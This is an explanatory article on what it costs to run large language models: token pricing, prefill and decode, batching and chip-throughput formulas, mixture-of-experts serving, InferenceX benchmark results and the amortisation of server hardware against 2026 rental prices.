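# What it costs to run a language model, and whether investment can make tokens nearly free

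## What a token is, how it is sold, and what "nearly free" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters) until the predictions are good. Running the finished model to answer people's requests is called inference, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Inference needs specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and electricity, which costs far less. Once a company owns the chips, one more answer costs it almost nothing, but it still charges customers to cover the price of the chips. How far investment could lower that charge depends on which cost is meant, and people often use the same words for different costs.

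The industry counts its output in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often parts of words. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, estimates on its *Pricing* page that a token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. At that rate, a 300-word email is about 400 tokens, and a 7,500-word contract is about 10,000. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, charges separate rates for input, cached input and output tokens.

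### One request, from arrival to answer

Suppose a lawyer sends the 10,000-token contract to a model and asks for a summary. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* describes what happens next. The request goes to a gateway, which checks the customer's account and handles billing, and then to a load balancer, which passes it to one of many servers. Any large website has both. Software on the server splits the text into tokens, and a scheduler puts the request into a batch, a group of requests that the chips process together.

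The chips then process the request in two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, they read the input. All 10,000 tokens are available from the start, so the chips can work on thousands of them in parallel. For each token, the model computes intermediate results that it will need later, and the server keeps these in memory. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Each step takes a complete pass through the model, and the chips must fetch the parameters from memory again for every pass. A 600-word summary is about 800 tokens, so writing it takes roughly 800 passes, while reading the whole contract may have taken only a handful. Many current models also write long reasoning before the visible answer, and providers generally bill that as output.

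Batching makes decode affordable because one fetch of the parameters serves every request in the batch. A bigger batch lowers the cost of each request but makes each customer wait longer, as mlechner explains.

Now the lawyer asks a second question about the same contract. If the server has kept the intermediate results, it can load them and process only the new question instead of running prefill on all 10,000 tokens again. This is a cache read, and providers charge a fraction of the normal input price for it.

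### Reading a price list

These are the standard rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's own price page, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |

An API price is a charge per million tokens for using a model that runs on the provider's machines. (An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests.) Output costs five times as much as input in every row. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its top public model, also lists $8 for input and $40 for output, with cache reads at $0.20.

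Output tokens cost more than input tokens because decode takes up more of the machine's time per token than prefill does, but this does not explain why the ratio should be exactly five. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives the April 2026 launch price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small Chinese model, as $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, a ratio of two. Model design and commercial choice probably each account for some of the difference between these ratios.

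At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, the lawyer's first request costs about 13 cents. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens to process input, or $10 to process it and store it for 30 minutes, so the contract costs 10 cents with storage. The 800-token summary adds 3.2 cents. For the second question, reading the contract from the cache costs 0.4 cents, while processing it again would cost 8 cents, so the first reuse saves more than the 2-cent storage surcharge.

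The saving is much larger for agents, which are models that do a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. At each step, the agent's software sends the model the conversation so far. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation grows to 100,000 tokens, but the model receives 2.45 million tokens of old conversation in total. Those old tokens would cost $19.60 at GPT-6.2 Astra's full input price, but 98 cents as cache reads.

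The price of a token also depends on speed, even for the same model on the same day. A customer who can wait up to eight hours pays $24 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, 40% below the standard rate. The "Ultrafast" rate is $120 per million, which OpenAI will double in March 2027. mlechner attributes speed tiers like these to batch size and queue priority: the model is the same, but a fast request shares the chips with fewer others.

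### Five ways to get tokens

A customer who pays an API price pays only for use. If the customer's software sends nothing all weekend, the customer owes nothing for it, and the provider has to find other work for its machines or leave them idle. Cloud companies resell some models on similar terms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude Fable 5.2.

Subscribers pay a monthly fee instead of paying per token, usually with a limit on use. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in plans for individuals and organisations. Below the limit, another question costs the subscriber nothing extra, which may be why many people think tokens are already free.

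Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Modular, which sells inference software, names Together AI and Fireworks in its handbook *Serverless vs. self-hosted LLM inference* among the firms that host such models and charge by use. The customer still pays per token, but can switch to another host of the same model if the price goes up.

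Self-hosting means running an open-weight model on rented or owned chips, so the buyer pays for machines rather than tokens. According to mlechner, in February 2026 an Amazon server with one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost $6.88 an hour on demand, while a three-year reservation with a smaller cloud company probably cost a little over $1 an hour. To get the lower rate, the buyer must pay for every hour, even when the chip is idle. A buyer who owns the chips pays for them up front, then pays for electricity, space and repairs. Modular points out that self-hosting also involves work an API customer never sees, such as monitoring the system, moving large files, keeping spare capacity for breakdowns, and dealing with servers that start slowly because they have to load a model into memory.

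Self-hosting can still be cheaper for a heavy user. The break-even volume is the number of tokens per month above which self-hosting costs less than using the API, and it depends largely on how busy the buyer can keep the machines.

### Fixed, marginal and full cost

A company runs a 50-seat coach once a day. The vehicle, driver, maintenance and fuel to move the coach empty cost $300 a trip. Each passenger's weight adds 20 cents of fuel.

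The $300 is a fixed cost, which the company pays whether or not anyone gets on. The marginal cost of a passenger is 20 cents, as long as there is an empty seat. The full cost per passenger is $6.20 when the coach is full and $30.20 when it carries ten people. A company that sold every ticket for 20 cents would cover its marginal cost but go bankrupt because it would never recover the $300. Once the coach is full, the marginal cost rises above 20 cents, because passenger 51 needs a second coach.

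Inference has the same structure. The largest fixed cost is usually the hardware. Its amortised cost is the purchase price, plus the cost of the money tied up in it, spread over the machine's working life. The marginal cost of a token on a machine that is already paid for and has room to spare is mainly electricity. The full cost per token is the total cost of amortised hardware, electricity, site, maintenance and staff, divided by the number of tokens the machine actually produced. Utilisation is the number of tokens produced as a share of what the machine could produce when full. Higher utilisation lowers the full cost per token, just as carrying more passengers lowers the cost per passenger.

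### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known version of the claim that tokens will become nearly free borrows the phrase "too cheap to meter" from nuclear power. In the history *Too Cheap to Meter*, Wellock, the US nuclear regulator's historian, traces the phrase to a 1954 speech to science writers by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Strauss said that a serious government body should not make predictions, but that "as a person, I suffer from no such inhibition". Wellock concludes that Strauss spoke only for himself.

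The comparison with nuclear power, which was supposed to become "too cheap to meter", fits AI better than those who use it may intend. Most of the cost of nuclear power is in building the plant rather than fueling it, so customers still had to pay for electricity even though the marginal cost was low. Strictly, "too cheap to meter" means that measuring use is more trouble than it is worth. The seller can then charge a flat fee, as many internet providers do, without making the service free.

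Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the AI version of the claim several times. In May 2025 he told Senator Ted Budd that the cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). He argued that chips and network equipment will get cheaper and cheaper because robots will eventually make them, whereas "an electron is an electron". A month later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he made the same prediction about electricity, again provided that data centre production is automated, and added that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". By July, Fortune (2025) was quoting him as saying that "we're about to deliver" it. His earlier essay *Three Observations* had based its optimism on a roughly tenfold yearly fall in the cost of using a given level of AI.

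An owner with an idle machine can already produce another token for little more than the cost of the electricity. The condition about robots matters because Altman is predicting that hardware will become so cheap that the full cost of a token also falls to about that level.

Token prices would still have to fall a long way to approach the cost of electricity. Altman's essay puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar pays for the electricity for about 29,000 queries. A 400-token answer from GPT-6.2 Sol costs 0.4 cents at the standard rate, over a hundred times as much as the electricity for one such query. The comparison is crude, since the two figures come from different models and years, and Altman gave no method for the energy figure. But even with a large error, electricity would be a small part of the price.

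Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports Altman's later remarks at a conference in March 2026. He expected people to buy intelligence "from us on a meter", but also wanted it to be too cheap to meter, while conceding that the phrase "didn't quite work" for energy. In Gizmodo's summary of the argument, when demand outgrows the supply of computing power, companies must either charge more per token or turn customers away. 李's *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, a Chinese-language report of a 2026 interview at Stanford University, reports Altman as saying that the shortage may last for as long as AI keeps improving, because people use more of it whenever it gets better or cheaper. If that is right, prices could stay well above cost for years, however little electricity a token needs.

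### Three things "nearly free" can mean

"Nearly free" can mean a low marginal cost to the owner of the machine, a low price to the buyer, or a low cost per task. Cost per task is everything spent to get one piece of work done, including failed attempts, tools and the time of the people who check the result. Any of these can be low while the others are not.

When a provider has idle chips, as it may at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, generating another answer costs it little more than the electricity. The customer still pays the same API price as at noon on Monday. Providers don't have to pass on their low marginal cost, and one that always did would never recover what it paid for the chips.

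A token's price can also be low because investors are covering part of its cost. This subsidy lasts as long as the investors are willing to fund it. One sign of it is a negative serving margin, which means that customers pay less than it costs to serve them. The serving margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of answering customers' requests, but not the cost of research and training.

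Cheap tokens do not guarantee cheap work either. At the DeepSeek launch price above, a model could read 100,000 tokens of contracts and write 20,000 tokens of notes for about 2 cents. If a lawyer at $200 an hour then spends half an hour checking the notes, the task costs $100.02, and free tokens would save only the 2 cents. Total spending can also rise while prices fall. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many different models, showing that the cost per token fell to 43.3% of its April 2026 level by the autumn while total spending rose. Woolf attributes this to models improving faster than they are getting cheaper.

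On the other hand, work can be cheap even when tokens are not. In a worked example, Anthropic prices an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5 at 70.5 cents, 8 cents of it for running the session and the rest for 65,000 tokens. Output from that model costs $25 per million tokens, nearly 90 times DeepSeek's launch price. Yet the 70 cents will hardly matter to a programmer's employer, whether the code works or takes the programmer an afternoon to repair.

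## Estimating how many tokens a machine can produce

The full cost of a token is the machine's cost divided by the number of tokens it produces, so the first step is to estimate that number. A single chip's output is limited by how fast it reads its memory and how fast it does arithmetic, and both speeds are listed on its data sheet. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) builds a model of serving costs from these two speeds, starting with one chip, short inputs and a language model that uses all its parameters for every token.

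### The ceiling for one chip

At every decode step, the chip reads all the model's parameters from memory. For each request in the batch, it also does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The formulas need five symbols:

- N is the number of parameters.
- p is the number of bytes that one parameter takes up.
- B is the memory bandwidth, in bytes per second.
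- C is the arithmetic speed, in operations per second.
- b is the batch size, the number of requests that share the step.

Reading takes pN/B seconds, however many requests there are. Arithmetic takes 2Nb/C seconds, so it grows with the batch. The chip can do both at once, and whichever takes longer decides how long the step lasts:

time per step = max( pN/B , 2Nb/C )

Every request gets one new token per step, so this is also how long each user waits for a token. The step yields b tokens in total. Dividing by b gives the chip time that each token uses up:

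chip time per token = max( pN/(bB) , 2N/C )

A bigger batch reduces only the reading term. It stops helping when reading and arithmetic take equally long, and solving pN/B = 2Nb/C for b gives the best batch size:

b* = pC/(2B)

N cancels out, so the best batch size depends on the chip and the number format but not on the model's size. Adding requests lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone down until the batch reaches b*, after which more requests make everyone wait longer with no further savings.

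For example, a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each might run on one H100 that rents for $2 an hour. Erdil puts the chip's speed at 10^15 operations per second and its bandwidth at 3.3 terabytes per second. The parameters fill 16 gigabytes, which the chip reads in 4.85 milliseconds for each token, so a single user gets 206 tokens per second. At that speed, a million tokens take 81 minutes and cost $2.69. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds. The best batch size is the one at which the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters, which is 2 × 10^15 / (2 × 3.3 × 10^12), or about 303.

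| Batch size | Time per step | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total | Chip rental per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 206 | $2.69 |
| 10 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 2,060 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 20,600 | $0.027 |
| 303 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 62,500 | $0.009 |
| 1,000 | 16 ms | 63 | 62,500 | $0.009 |

The cost falls by a factor of 300 across the first four rows, but users would notice no difference between them. Storing the parameters in 8 bits would halve the reading time, and the H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. So b* would stay the same, and every cost in the table would halve.

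### Why real systems cost more

Nobody sells tokens from this kind of model on this kind of chip for close to $0.009 per million. In 2024 the hosting company Fireworks charged about $0.20 per million tokens for Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and served it at around 400 tokens per second. That is more than twenty times as much. Erdil estimates that chip rental made up more than half of Fireworks' price, so the markup accounts for at most a factor of two of the difference.

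Part of the gap arises because chips run slower than their data sheets advertise. Erdil assumes that a working H100 sustains 70% of its advertised arithmetic speed and 75% of its advertised bandwidth, which raises the floor to about 1.3 cents and the single-user cost to $3.59. The chip also loses about 4 microseconds starting each of the many small programs, called kernels, that make up a pass through the model. These delays matter far more when a step lasts 1 millisecond than when it lasts 50, where they are hardly noticeable.

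An August 2026 report in *InferenceX Articles*, published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, shows roughly how large this loss can be. It considers a server with eight B200s, Nvidia chips one generation newer than the H100, which together can read 64 terabytes per second. At 4 bits, GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, has to read about 21 gigabytes per token, so if bandwidth were the only limit, a single user could get about 3,000 tokens per second. The best result with ordinary serving software was 256. TileRT, a program that replaces the many kernels with one that runs continuously, reached 494 at 8 bits, where the bandwidth limit is about 1,500, but it could serve only one request at a time. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to the time chips spend starting, stopping and synchronising their many kernels. It adds that bandwidth doubles or triples with each chip generation, but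 memory latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, has not improved.

The floor also applies only when the server has 303 requests to process at once. With only ten, each token costs more, even though the chip could handle more requests.

### Several chips, and the price of speed

Fireworks' 400 tokens per second is about twice what one H100 can manage at 16 bits, since the chip cannot read 16 gigabytes more than 206 times a second. One way past this limit is to split the model across G chips, each of which reads only its own share. But the chips then have to combine their partial results, usually four times per layer of the model, and they wait while the data travels:

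time per step = communication + max( pN/(GB) , 2Nb/(GC) )

Erdil approximates the time for each exchange as 2(√G − 1) microseconds, where G is the number of chips. Adding chips therefore shortens the reading but lengthens the communication, and beyond some point it slows the model down. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so each step needs 128 exchanges. On 11 chips, communication takes 0.59 milliseconds and reading takes 0.44, for a speed of 966 tokens per second. A twelfth chip would slow the model down slightly. For Llama 3 70B, the fastest arrangement is 26 chips, which produce 234 tokens per second.

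In this version of the model, the fastest token costs only about three times as much as the cheapest. When a large language model runs on the number of chips that makes it fastest, communication takes about twice as long as reading, so the whole step takes about three times as long as the reading alone. The batch size can stay at b*, where a step that took only the reading time would produce tokens at the lowest possible cost.

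Erdil calls this result "not realistic" because the calculation assumes that the links between chips can carry unlimited amounts of data. Each request in the batch adds to the data that the chips must send each other in every exchange, so a provider that wants speed has to shrink the batch. Fewer requests then share each read of the parameters. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, increasing the speed for each user about tenfold, from 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each chip's output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200, which made each token about thirty times as expensive.

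Erdil's full model includes limited links, start-up delays and the discounts on data-sheet speeds. Erdil chooses a point on the curve by assuming that customers value a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed, which fits market data from 2024. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, this gives a machine with eight H100s and a batch of 127, running at 69 tokens per second per user. The machine produces about 8,800 tokens per second, or 760 million a day if it is always full, at $0.52 per million. The paper opens with the question of whether a provider is doing well if it runs Llama 3 70B on eight H100s at 70 tokens per second per user and uses 15% of the hardware's capacity. In the full model, 8,800 tokens per second also uses 15% of the chips' rated arithmetic, so the provider is already doing about as well as it can with ordinary decoding.

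Storing the parameters in fewer bits reduces how much data the machine must read and lets the model fit on fewer chips. In Erdil's model, serving Llama 3 70B to customers who care somewhat more about speed costs $0.70 per million tokens on 13 chips at 16 bits, and $0.23 on four chips at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also produces 122 tokens per second rather than 83, but the lower precision can make a model's answers worse.

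Speculative decoding produces more than one token per pass. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The checking rule ensures that the output follows the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone. If each predicted token has an 80% chance of being accepted and the small model predicts four at a time, Erdil's formula gives about three tokens per pass. For Llama 3.1 405B, this doubles the speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a slightly higher cost.

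Some newer models can make the guesses themselves, which engineers call multi-token prediction. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that this method cut the cost on one Nvidia system from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. That saving of over 95% seems larger than Erdil's doubling of speed would explain. The comparison probably used a speed that the machine could barely reach without the method, and costs rise steeply near that limit.

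Using the full model, Erdil estimates that decode uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than prefill at practical speeds. OpenAI and Anthropic charge five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, which is at the top of that range.

### Long conversations

So far the calculation has left out the intermediate results that the server keeps for each request, called the KV cache. To write a new token, the chips normally have to read the KV cache for the entire conversation so far. All requests in a batch share the parameters, but each has its own KV cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache the chips read per token.

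Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, a French open-weight model with 123 billion parameters. Its KV cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token of conversation. After 100,000 tokens, the cache is 36 gigabytes, and the chips must read all of it again for every token they generate. The parameters take up 244 gigabytes, so once the batch holds more than seven such conversations, reading the caches takes longer than reading the parameters. On H100s at $2 an hour, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, and changing the batch size doesn't lower that cost.

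Speculative decoding helps because one memory read can then serve several tokens, but a different model design helps more. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its KV cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral's, though this requires extra arithmetic. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore cost very different amounts to run on long documents.

### Models that use a fraction of their parameters

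Most of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Their parameters form many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token.

The arithmetic falls accordingly, because only the active parameters count. Memory reading is more complicated, because different requests need different experts. If each token uses one expert in s, chosen at random, a batch of b requests needs this share of the experts:

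share read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

With s = 32, a single request reads 3% of the experts, about as much as a small model would require, but 32 requests read 64% and 100 requests read 96%. To justify reading nearly all the experts, the batch must be much larger than for an ordinary model. The best batch size grows with the ratio of total to active parameters, which is about 33 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Given an H100's balance of arithmetic and bandwidth, the best batch for that model is roughly 10,000 simultaneous requests.

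SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives costs for running this model on GB200 chips, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72. A million tokens cost 5.7 cents at about 9,900 simultaneous requests, 8.5 cents at 1,800 and 99 cents at 41. The match with 10,000 is probably luck, since these chips differ from the H100 and the test included long inputs. Still, a company serving 41 requests at a time cannot run such a model at anything near a large provider's cost per token.

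Big providers spread the experts over many chips. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which has 256 experts. With 64 chips instead of eight, each chip holds four experts instead of 32, so it can serve many more requests for every expert it reads. This works only if the links between chips are fast. Nvidia's racks connect 72 chips directly, while a standard server connects eight. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, this difference tripled the peak output per chip for Kimi K2.5, another mixture-of-experts model, from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens per second.

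### Measuring it: InferenceX

With so many complications, anyone buying a machine would rather have measurements than estimates. The largest public collection is SemiAnalysis' InferenceX, which began in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. In *InferenceMAX*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) argued for continuous testing, because new chips arrive about once a year but serving software improves every day.

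SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark that uses public scripts to run each combination of chip, software, model and number format on real hardware, and publishes the logs with the results. The tests originally ran every night, but there are now too many combinations, so they rerun when something changes. Each test varies the number of simultaneous users to produce a curve of output per chip against speed per user. SemiAnalysis calculates the cost per token by dividing an hourly price for the chip by the number of tokens the chip processes in an hour.

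The older tests use requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out ("8K/1K"). AgentX (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a newer test, imitates coding agents. It is based on 393 recorded sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It replaces the words in them with synthetic text but keeps the length of each message, the pauses, the helper agents and the amount of repeated context. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and the server could take most of the input from its cache.

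The table shows some results from August to November 2026, all at 4-bit precision. They come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, *Agentic Inference Costs* and *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. The GB300 and B300 are Nvidia chips from the generation after the H100, and the MI355X is their main rival from AMD.

| Model | Test | Chip | Tokens/s per user | Cost per million tokens, input and output together |
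|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AgentX | GB300 | 103 | $0.008 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AgentX | GB300 | 168 | $0.029 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AgentX | GB300 | 234 | $0.11 |
| Kimi K3 | AgentX | GB300 | 50 | $0.038 |
| Kimi K3 | AgentX | MI355X | 50 | $0.063 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | AgentX | MI355X | 50 | $0.006 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 8K/1K | MI355X | 50 | $0.051 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 8K/1K | B300 | 50 | $0.036 |
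| Qwen3.5 397B | 8K/1K | B300 | 200 | $0.119 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8K/1K | B300 | 200 | $1.41 |

The $0.008 in the first row is below the theoretical floor for the 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, although DeepSeek V4 Pro is 200 times as large. Newer chips and 4-bit numbers explain some of this, but the main reason is that SemiAnalysis counts cache reads as tokens. Cache reads cost very little, and they make up nearly all the tokens in AgentX. In the two Qwen3.5 rows for the MI355X, the chip, precision and speed are the same, but a token costs about eight times as much in the 8K/1K test, where the server has to process all the input afresh.

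To compare $0.008 with a price list, we can assign the whole cost to the output. At the median lengths, about one token in 214 is output, so the cost is roughly $1.70 per million output tokens. Medians allow only a rough estimate, since longer requests have a higher share of output. By the same arithmetic, at SemiAnalysis' price of $2.31 per chip-hour, each GB300 processes about 80,000 tokens per second, of which perhaps 400 are output.

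Increasing the speed of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 103 to 234 tokens per second raises its cost by a factor of 14, because the machine handles only about two sessions at once instead of 415. This increase is far above the threefold limit in Erdil's simplified model, but it is consistent with the explanation that the limit fails when batches are small.

All these costs apply to a very large cloud company that owns its chips and keeps them as busy as the chips in the test. A smaller buyer pays more per chip-hour and will rarely have 415 coding agents running at once.

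### What vendors do with the numbers

In October 2025, two days after the InferenceMAX benchmark launched, the press reported Nvidia's claim that its B200 could produce tokens for "two cents per million". The figure came from the benchmark and there is no reason to doubt it, but it is a single point on the curve for one model, gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model less than a tenth of the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. As the table above shows, a different model, a faster service or a different mix of input and output could change the cost by a factor of ten or more in either direction. Nvidia also claimed that a $5 million rack could earn $75 million in token revenue, which assumes that all the tokens are sold.

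Comparisons between chips leave even more room to choose what to measure. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference TCO & Architecture Analysis* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that engineering samples of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, gave five times the performance per dollar of the GB200 on DeepSeek R1. A later SemiAnalysis headline put Rubin's advantage on agent work at 67 times. Nvidia advertises that Rubin delivers "up to 30x" the output per megawatt of the GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user.

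Such figures can all be correct. As an older chip nears its top speed, its batch shrinks to one or two users and its cost per token rises sharply, while a newer chip at the same speed may still serve a hundred. A vendor that chooses the speed can therefore make the ratio between the two costs as large as it likes. A buyer should use the ratio at the speed its own users need and ignore any "up to" figure.

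### Gains on the same chips

Serving software improves as well as chips, so a machine that a company already owns often produces more tokens a few months later. In one example from SemiAnalysis, a round of improvements raised the output of 16 B200s running DeepSeek R1 from 508 to 907 tokens per second per chip. In another, the peak for Qwen3.5 on AMD's MI355X rose from 1,300 to 6,400 between February and May 2026.

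SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* records the largest increase, 110-fold in 26 days, from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per chip. This case is also the least typical, because the first figure dates from the day after the model's release, when the software could barely run it on AMD chips, and the later figure benefits from a switch to 4-bit parameters.

The GB300, which already ran DeepSeek V4 Pro well in August 2026, is a better guide to ordinary progress. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gave a cost that month of $0.02 per million tokens at 97 tokens per second per user. By November the cost had fallen to $0.008, at 103 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis used the same price per chip-hour both times, so each chip must have been processing about two and a half times as many tokens per hour, most likely because of better software and settings.

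Many of the improvements are mundane. Quilici and colleagues describe serving software that prepared a new kernel for almost every request, because conversations differed in length. Using one kernel for all lengths raised output by 27%, without making any calculation faster. Another program reconverted the whole conversation into tokens at every turn. Converting only the new part cut the time for this step from 185 milliseconds to 11.

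Other gains in output make users wait longer. One change made the server alternate more often between reading new inputs and writing answers, which raised output by 141% but also raised the median wait for the first word from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Quilici and colleagues also report a bug that put cached data in the wrong place when it moved between chips. In a test with 127,500 tokens of shared context, the system gave 2 correct answers out of 128 before the fix and 128 afterwards. A benchmark that measured only speed would have missed the bug, so anyone who adopts a faster configuration should check its answers as well.

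Hardware gains are hard to separate from software gains when comparing chip generations. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* reports that a B300 gives 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100, but the B300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit ones. Ibarra and colleagues note that Rubin's fivefold lead over the GB200 would be larger if the GB200 were running its early 2025 software. Software improvements since then had made the GB200 faster on chips its owners had already paid for.

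## Spreading the price of hardware over its tokens

Once an owner knows how many tokens a machine can produce, the next step is to convert its purchase price into an hourly cost. This takes one formula and a few assumptions. People argue mostly about the assumptions, especially how long the hardware will last.

### The example server

The example server is an invented machine with eight AI chips. It is an illustration, and its inputs are round numbers:

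| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Price, installed | $400,000 |
| Working life | 5 years, with no resale value |
| Cost of capital | 10% a year |
| Power | 12 kilowatts |
| Electricity price | $0.08 per kilowatt-hour |
| Site and maintenance | $3 an hour |
| Output when full | 20,000 output tokens per second |

The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect on the money they put in. Dividing $400,000 by five years gives $80,000 a year, which would repay the $400,000 but provide no return.

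The annuity formula gives the equal yearly payment that returns the price and also pays the expected return on whatever the owner has not yet paid back. A payment of A dollars that arrives t years from now is worth A/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the cost of capital. Adding up n yearly payments gives

value today = A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Setting this equal to the purchase price P and solving for A gives

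A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For the example server, (1.1)^−5 is 0.6209, so A is $40,000 / 0.3791, or $105,519 a year. In the first year, $40,000 of the payment is interest and $65,519 repays the price. By the fifth year, the interest falls to $9,593. Over its life, the $400,000 machine costs its owner about $527,600.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the hardware costs $12.05 an hour. At 20,000 tokens per second, the server produces 72 million tokens an hour.

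| | Per hour | Per million tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $12.05 | $0.167 | 75% |
| Electricity | $0.96 | $0.013 | 6% |
| Site and maintenance | $3.00 | $0.042 | 19% |
| Total | $16.01 | $0.222 | 100% |

The server therefore makes a million tokens for 22 cents when it is full, and electricity accounts for 1.3 cents of that. This figure counts only output tokens, whereas SemiAnalysis' costs also count input tokens.

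The result depends on how long the server lasts and on the owner's cost of capital. The table shows the cost per million tokens for other values of these two, with everything else unchanged.

| Working life | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $0.27 | $0.29 | $0.31 | $0.33 |
| 5 years | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.22 | $0.24 |
| 7 years | $0.15 | $0.16 | $0.19 | $0.21 |

A large company that raises money at 5% and runs its servers for seven years makes tokens for half what they cost a start-up that pays 15% and replaces its servers after three. Each extra year of use saves less than the one before. At 10%, going from three years to five saves 9 cents per million tokens, and going from five to seven saves 4. Even a server that lasted forever would produce tokens at 12 cents per million, because financing $400,000 at 10% costs $40,000 a year indefinitely. A longer life alone therefore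 can't bring the full cost near the cost of electricity, and the hardware itself would have to become much cheaper or faster.

### Checking the inputs against 2026 prices

An August 2026 guide to self-hosting from Red Hat, a software company, spreads the price of a $500,000 server over four years, which comes to about $10,400 a month, excluding the cost of capital. If the $400,000 example server cost $500,000 instead, its tokens would cost 26 cents per million.

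The cost per token barely depends on the price of electricity, which varies widely from place to place. Doubling that price to 16 cents per kilowatt-hour would add 1.3 cents per million tokens. The site and maintenance charge is less certain and matters more. It comes to about $2,190 a month, which has to cover space, cooling, repairs and engineers' time. That is too little for a company with one server, though it may be enough for a company with thousands, where each engineer looks after many.

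Modular's *Inference cost* shows how much staff can add to the cost of tokens. Its calculator starts with one chip that costs $2 an hour and produces 2,500 tokens per second at full load. The example server has the same figures per chip, since its eight chips cost $16.01 an hour, or $2.00 each. The calculator then adds $10,000 a month for everything besides the chips. Adding that amount to the cost of a single example server would raise the cost per million tokens from 22 cents to 41, even if the server were always full.

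Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Reasoning* (Jungo and An, 2026) puts the hourly cost of the chip used to run its translation models at $0.79, using a method that adds up depreciation, power and maintenance. Part of the difference from $2.00 is that this method leaves out the cost of capital.

Rents are much higher than any of these figures, and reported rents vary by source. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers. According to Modular, Amazon charged $5.97 an hour that month for a reserved block of time.

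The company Ornn publishes an index of what customers actually pay. The September figures below come from a Korean report, 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and the November figures come from a Chinese one, SpaceX资讯 (2026), *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.

| Chip | Ornn, early September | Ornn, late November | Amazon, October |
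|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | – | $5.97 |
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.53 | $7.90 |
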